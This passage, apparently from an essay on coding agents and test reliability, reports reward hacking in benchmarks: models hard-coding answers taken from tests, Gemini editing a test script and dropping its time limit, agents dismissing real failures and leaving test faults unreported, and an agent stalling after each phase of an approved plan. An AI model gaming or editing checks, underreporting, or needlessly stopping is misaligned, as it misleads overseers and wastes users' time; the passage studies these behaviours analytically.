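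The nine unfair problems in EvilGenie are less clear-cut, because most of their tests expect a correct answer but reject other correct ones. One problem gives a number N and asks for positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, any A works if M is 1, since every whole number is a multiple of 1. The test accepts only A = 20250126, which looks like a date.

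An agent can learn that number only from the test, yet returning it answers the problem correctly. Gabor and colleagues count such hard-coding as reward hacking, but write that it "could very reasonably be considered benign and aligned behavior". They leave open whether the text or the tests deserve more trust, and add that correcting a bad test may be right in ordinary software development.

The agents seem to have treated a narrow test differently from a false one. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on three. Gabor and colleagues cite gaming rates of about 0% and 5% for the same models on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, where the altered tests expect wrong answers. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an arbitrary correct answer than an incorrect one. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large.

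Hard-coding also gained the agents little. Of the nine programs that gamed these problems, five passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. That doesn't prove the five gave wrong answers, since the held-out tests may have been just as arbitrary.

The agent's response should depend on whether one program can satisfy both the text and the tests. For some of the problems, the expected output follows a rule that a reader could guess, such as taking the first valid answer in dictionary order. The agent can adopt that rule and mention it. For the problem with the date, a special case satisfies both, but the agent should tell the user that the test rejects other valid answers. In another kind of unfair problem, a test expects 0 where the text requires positive integers. No program can satisfy both, so the agent should report the conflict.

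#### What developers publish

The companies that train these models publish general rules for handling conflicts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists conflicting instructions and default behaviour on honesty among the subjects the Model Spec covers.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 to guide model development from 2027 onward. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, and that it forbids Microsoft's models to escape human control through deception or other means.

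Under that ranking, an agent couldn't justify breaking one of the code's rules by saying the task required a pass. But ranking rules above tasks doesn't help the agent choose between a user's written instruction and an assertion in the same user's tests. Anthropic's advice to Claude Code users favors the tests in practice, since Claude keeps working until the check it was given passes.

A reasonable default is to look at who wrote the test and when. If the user wrote it for this request, it is part of the request, and the agent should not overrule it without asking. An older test in the project records past behavior, which the user may now want to change. A test that the agent wrote has no authority of its own, because it only reflects the agent's reading of the request. Nobody appears to have tested this default on agents.

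### What to do after a failure

The evidence on flaky tests, faulty harnesses and wrong tests suggests this order of work:

1. Check that the run produced a verdict. If it produced none, count that as a failure and find out what stopped.
2. Rerun the test on the same code to see whether the failure is steady.
3. Run the test on a version known to be good.
4. Compare the expected result with the request, and find the sentence that supports or contradicts it.
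5. Repair the code if the request supports the test. If it doesn't, leave the test alone and report it.

Test runs end without a pass or a fail often enough that an agent should plan for it. The agent that built TinyMonOS ran its scripted tests 125 times, and ten of those runs ended that way, typically because the machine hung, a tool crashed or the build broke.

The right known-good version depends on the test. If the test covers behaviour that already worked, the agent can use the code from before its own first edit. A test for a new feature should fail on that code, so the agent needs a reference program instead, such as `calendar.isleap` for a leap-year function. Often no reference program exists, and the agent can only judge the test against the request.

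An agent can make later failures easier to diagnose by changing one thing at a time. Monperrus points out that when an agent uses a compiler it wrote to build an operating system it also wrote, a fault in either can produce the same symptom. The agent therefore rewrote the system's code for the new compiler while still building it with GCC, and ran the system test after each change. When it later switched to its own tools, it hit 14 of the session's 23 failures. It had already tested the rewritten code with the old tools, so it had good reason to suspect the new tools first.

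In EvilGenie, Gemini skipped this kind of check. After a failed run, it concluded that the test script handled input and output wrongly, and edited the script. The edit also removed the time limit. Gemini's final program passed under the original script, so the edit was unnecessary. Gemini could have tested the script without editing it by running a trivial program that was certainly correct.

When the test is at fault, the user needs to know. For the example with 1900, the agent could write:

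> `test_1900` expects `True`, but the request specifies the Gregorian calendar, in which 1900 is not a leap year. Python's `calendar.isleap` fails this test too. I have not changed the test. Should the program follow the test or the Gregorian calendar?

An agent may not report faults in the tests and test tools unless it is instructed to. In TinyMonOS, only one of the 12 such faults appeared in a commit message, the note a developer stores with each saved change. The agent also never strengthened the array test that had kept passing despite the faulty formula.

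Researchers have studied parts of this procedure. Companies have long rerun tests, and the limits of doing so are known. ImpossibleBench tested a strict prompt with instructions to write the kind of report described in step 5, and the prompt worked far better on short problems than on real projects. It is not known whether agents diagnose failures better when they have to follow all five steps.

### What to do after a pass

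A pass gives the agent no error message to investigate, so it has to look for reasons to doubt the result:

- **Who wrote the tests?** If the agent did, the tests may repeat its misreading of the request. A model that sees only the request, and not the code, can write a second set.
- **Did the agent revise the code against them?** If so, most of the wrong programs that remain will pass too, and the agent needs tests it has not yet used.
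- **What do they leave out?** The agent can list the requirements in the request and mark which ones have a test. It should also look for tests that never ran. In TinyMonOS, the test runner had no expected result for one program and skipped it, and the only sign was a line reading SKIP.
- **Who could alter the result?** The agent, the code under test and anyone who controls the build server are all candidates. A broken script can do it as well. The TinyMonOS agent discovered some false passes because an error line came directly before a success line. It then ran each step separately and printed its exit code, the number by which a program signals success or failure.

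The first two questions have the most experimental support, which comes from work on separate verifiers and on tests written without seeing the code. But Sion and April's verifier also blocked correct programs, so when a test in a new suite fails, the agent has to follow the procedure for failures before changing any code. TestJack's audits show that listing requirements exposes omissions in finished work, but not that an agent can find the omissions in its own work.

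#### One calculation, continued

In the earlier example, the agent revised a program until the visible suite passed. The probability that the program was correct was then 0.61, or odds of about 1.58. If the suite is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result on the same code, running it again doesn't change those odds. Correct and wrong programs that passed once will both pass again, so the second pass has a weight of 1.

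Suppose the agent runs a fresh suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. A pass has a weight of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17, which raises the odds that the program is correct to about 5.0 and the probability to 0.83. A failure has a weight of 0.05/0.70, which lowers the probability to 0.10.

The 30% has to be the rate for wrong programs that have already passed the visible suite. These are harder to catch, so a rate measured on all wrong programs will usually be too low.

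Passing a second fresh suite of the same strength would raise the probability that the program is correct from 0.83 to 0.94 if the two suites miss faults independently. If the second suite accepts 70% of the wrong programs that passed the first, the probability rises only to 0.87.

If the program fails and the agent repairs it, the suite is no longer an independent check, so the agent should hold back some tests for the repaired version.

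### When to ship, test further or ask

Whether 0.83 is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a person can review the program in one hour and would find any fault, and that a fault costs *L* hours more if it reaches users than if the reviewer finds it. If *p* is the probability that the program is correct, shipping it without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* hours. That is less than the hour of review when

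*p* > 1 − 1/*L*

If a fault wastes 3 hours, the agent can ship when the probability that the code is correct is above 0.67. That threshold rises to 0.95 if a fault wastes 20 hours, and to 0.999 if it wastes 1,000 hours.

The agent can also run the fresh suite first, then ship if the program passes and request a review if it fails. Say the suite costs a tenth of an hour. There is a 30.2% chance that the program fails it and needs the review, and an 11.6% chance that the program is wrong and passes anyway. The expected cost is then 0.1 + 0.302 + 0.116*L* hours. The table compares the options for a program that starts at 0.61:

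| Cost of a fault that reaches users | Ship now | Run the fresh suite first | Review now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.39 hours | 0.52 hours | 1 hour | Ship |
| 3 hours | 1.16 hours | 0.75 hours | 1 hour | Run the suite |
| 20 hours | 7.74 hours | 2.72 hours | 1 hour | Review |

Further testing minimizes expected lost time only when a fault would waste between about 1.5 and 5 hours. A test is worth running only if some result would change what the agent does next. If a fault would waste 20 hours, the agent should go straight to review, because even after a pass the probability that the program is correct is 0.83, below the required 0.95. This calculation ignores that a failing test could still help the reviewer locate the fault.

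It also assumes a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers miss faults and, like the maintainers in METR's study, sometimes reject acceptable work. For an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of customer records, *L* may be so large that no test result is enough to justify it, and the agent should get permission first.

These thresholds are calculated from invented loss values. They show which quantities matter, but no experiment has shown that agents make better decisions by using them.

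#### Questions about the request

More tests can't help when the request itself is unclear. The agent then has to compare the cost of a question with the cost of a wrong guess. It should ask if

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a user wants the Gregorian calendar. Asking would take three minutes of the user's time, and correcting a wrong guess would take two hours. Guessing would lead to 12 minutes of correction on average, so the agent should ask. At 99% sure, the average drops to 1.2 minutes, and the agent should go ahead but state its assumption.

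In one long session that Monperrus reports, the agent asked nine such multiple-choice questions, and the user answered eight and dismissed one. In seven of the eight, the user chose the option the agent had recommended. If the agent would have guessed wrong one time in eight without asking, a question saves time only when fixing a wrong guess would take more than eight times as long as answering. A two-minute question is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong guess would cause more than 16 minutes of rework.

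One in eight may be too low, because the label probably influenced some of the answers. Some questions were also about choices that would have been hard to reverse, such as the language for the whole system.

Even the user's answer can change. The agent asked what it meant for Claude to write 100% of the code, and the user agreed that the agent could use an existing assembler and linker. About four hours later, the user asked for a system built entirely with the agent's own tools.

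### Objections

Agents don't know the probabilities these calculations need, and a model's stated confidence may not supply them. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models judging finished code did barely better than guessing. The agent should take the rates from the developer's records where possible. Otherwise, it can check whether its decision changes across a plausible range of rates. If the fresh suite accepts anywhere from 10% to 50% of wrong programs, the example program's probability of being correct after a pass is between 0.94 and 0.75. If a fault would lose 3 hours of work, the agent should ship at either rate. If it would lose 10 hours, the threshold for shipping is 0.9, which is inside that range, so the agent should assume the worse rate and request a review.

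A more serious worry is that agents will use doubts about tests as an excuse to ignore real failures. The agents in *FeatureArc* already did something close to this, usually without running the test on the code they had started from. An agent should therefore assume that a consistent failure is real until it has shown otherwise. To dispute a test, it should supply the command it ran, the result on a known good version if one exists, and the sentence in the request that the test contradicts. It should still report the test as failing and should not edit or disable it without permission.

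Researchers could measure whether this works by mixing ImpossibleBench's altered tests with ordinary ones and counting how often an agent obeys a wrong test and how often it disputes a correct one. The strict prompt did not significantly reduce the number of ImpossibleBench's original contest problems that agents solved, but counting only solved problems would miss an agent that complained about a correct test and then passed it.

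Users may also object that an agent that keeps stopping wastes their time. In Monperrus's session, the agent usually stopped without asking a question. It worked through the first seven phases of the operating system without a pause, but stopped after every phase of the compiler and related tools, even though the user had already approved the plan. Half of the user's 28 prompts were three words or fewer, such as "go" or "proceed", and added no information. The agent's 6.2 hours of work on those tools were spread over four days, though the gaps include nights.

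An agent can avoid much of this delay by continuing with an approved plan and saving its questions for decisions that the tests and the request can't settle. While it waits, it can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. For `is_leap`, it can write the code for every year except 1900 before the user replies.
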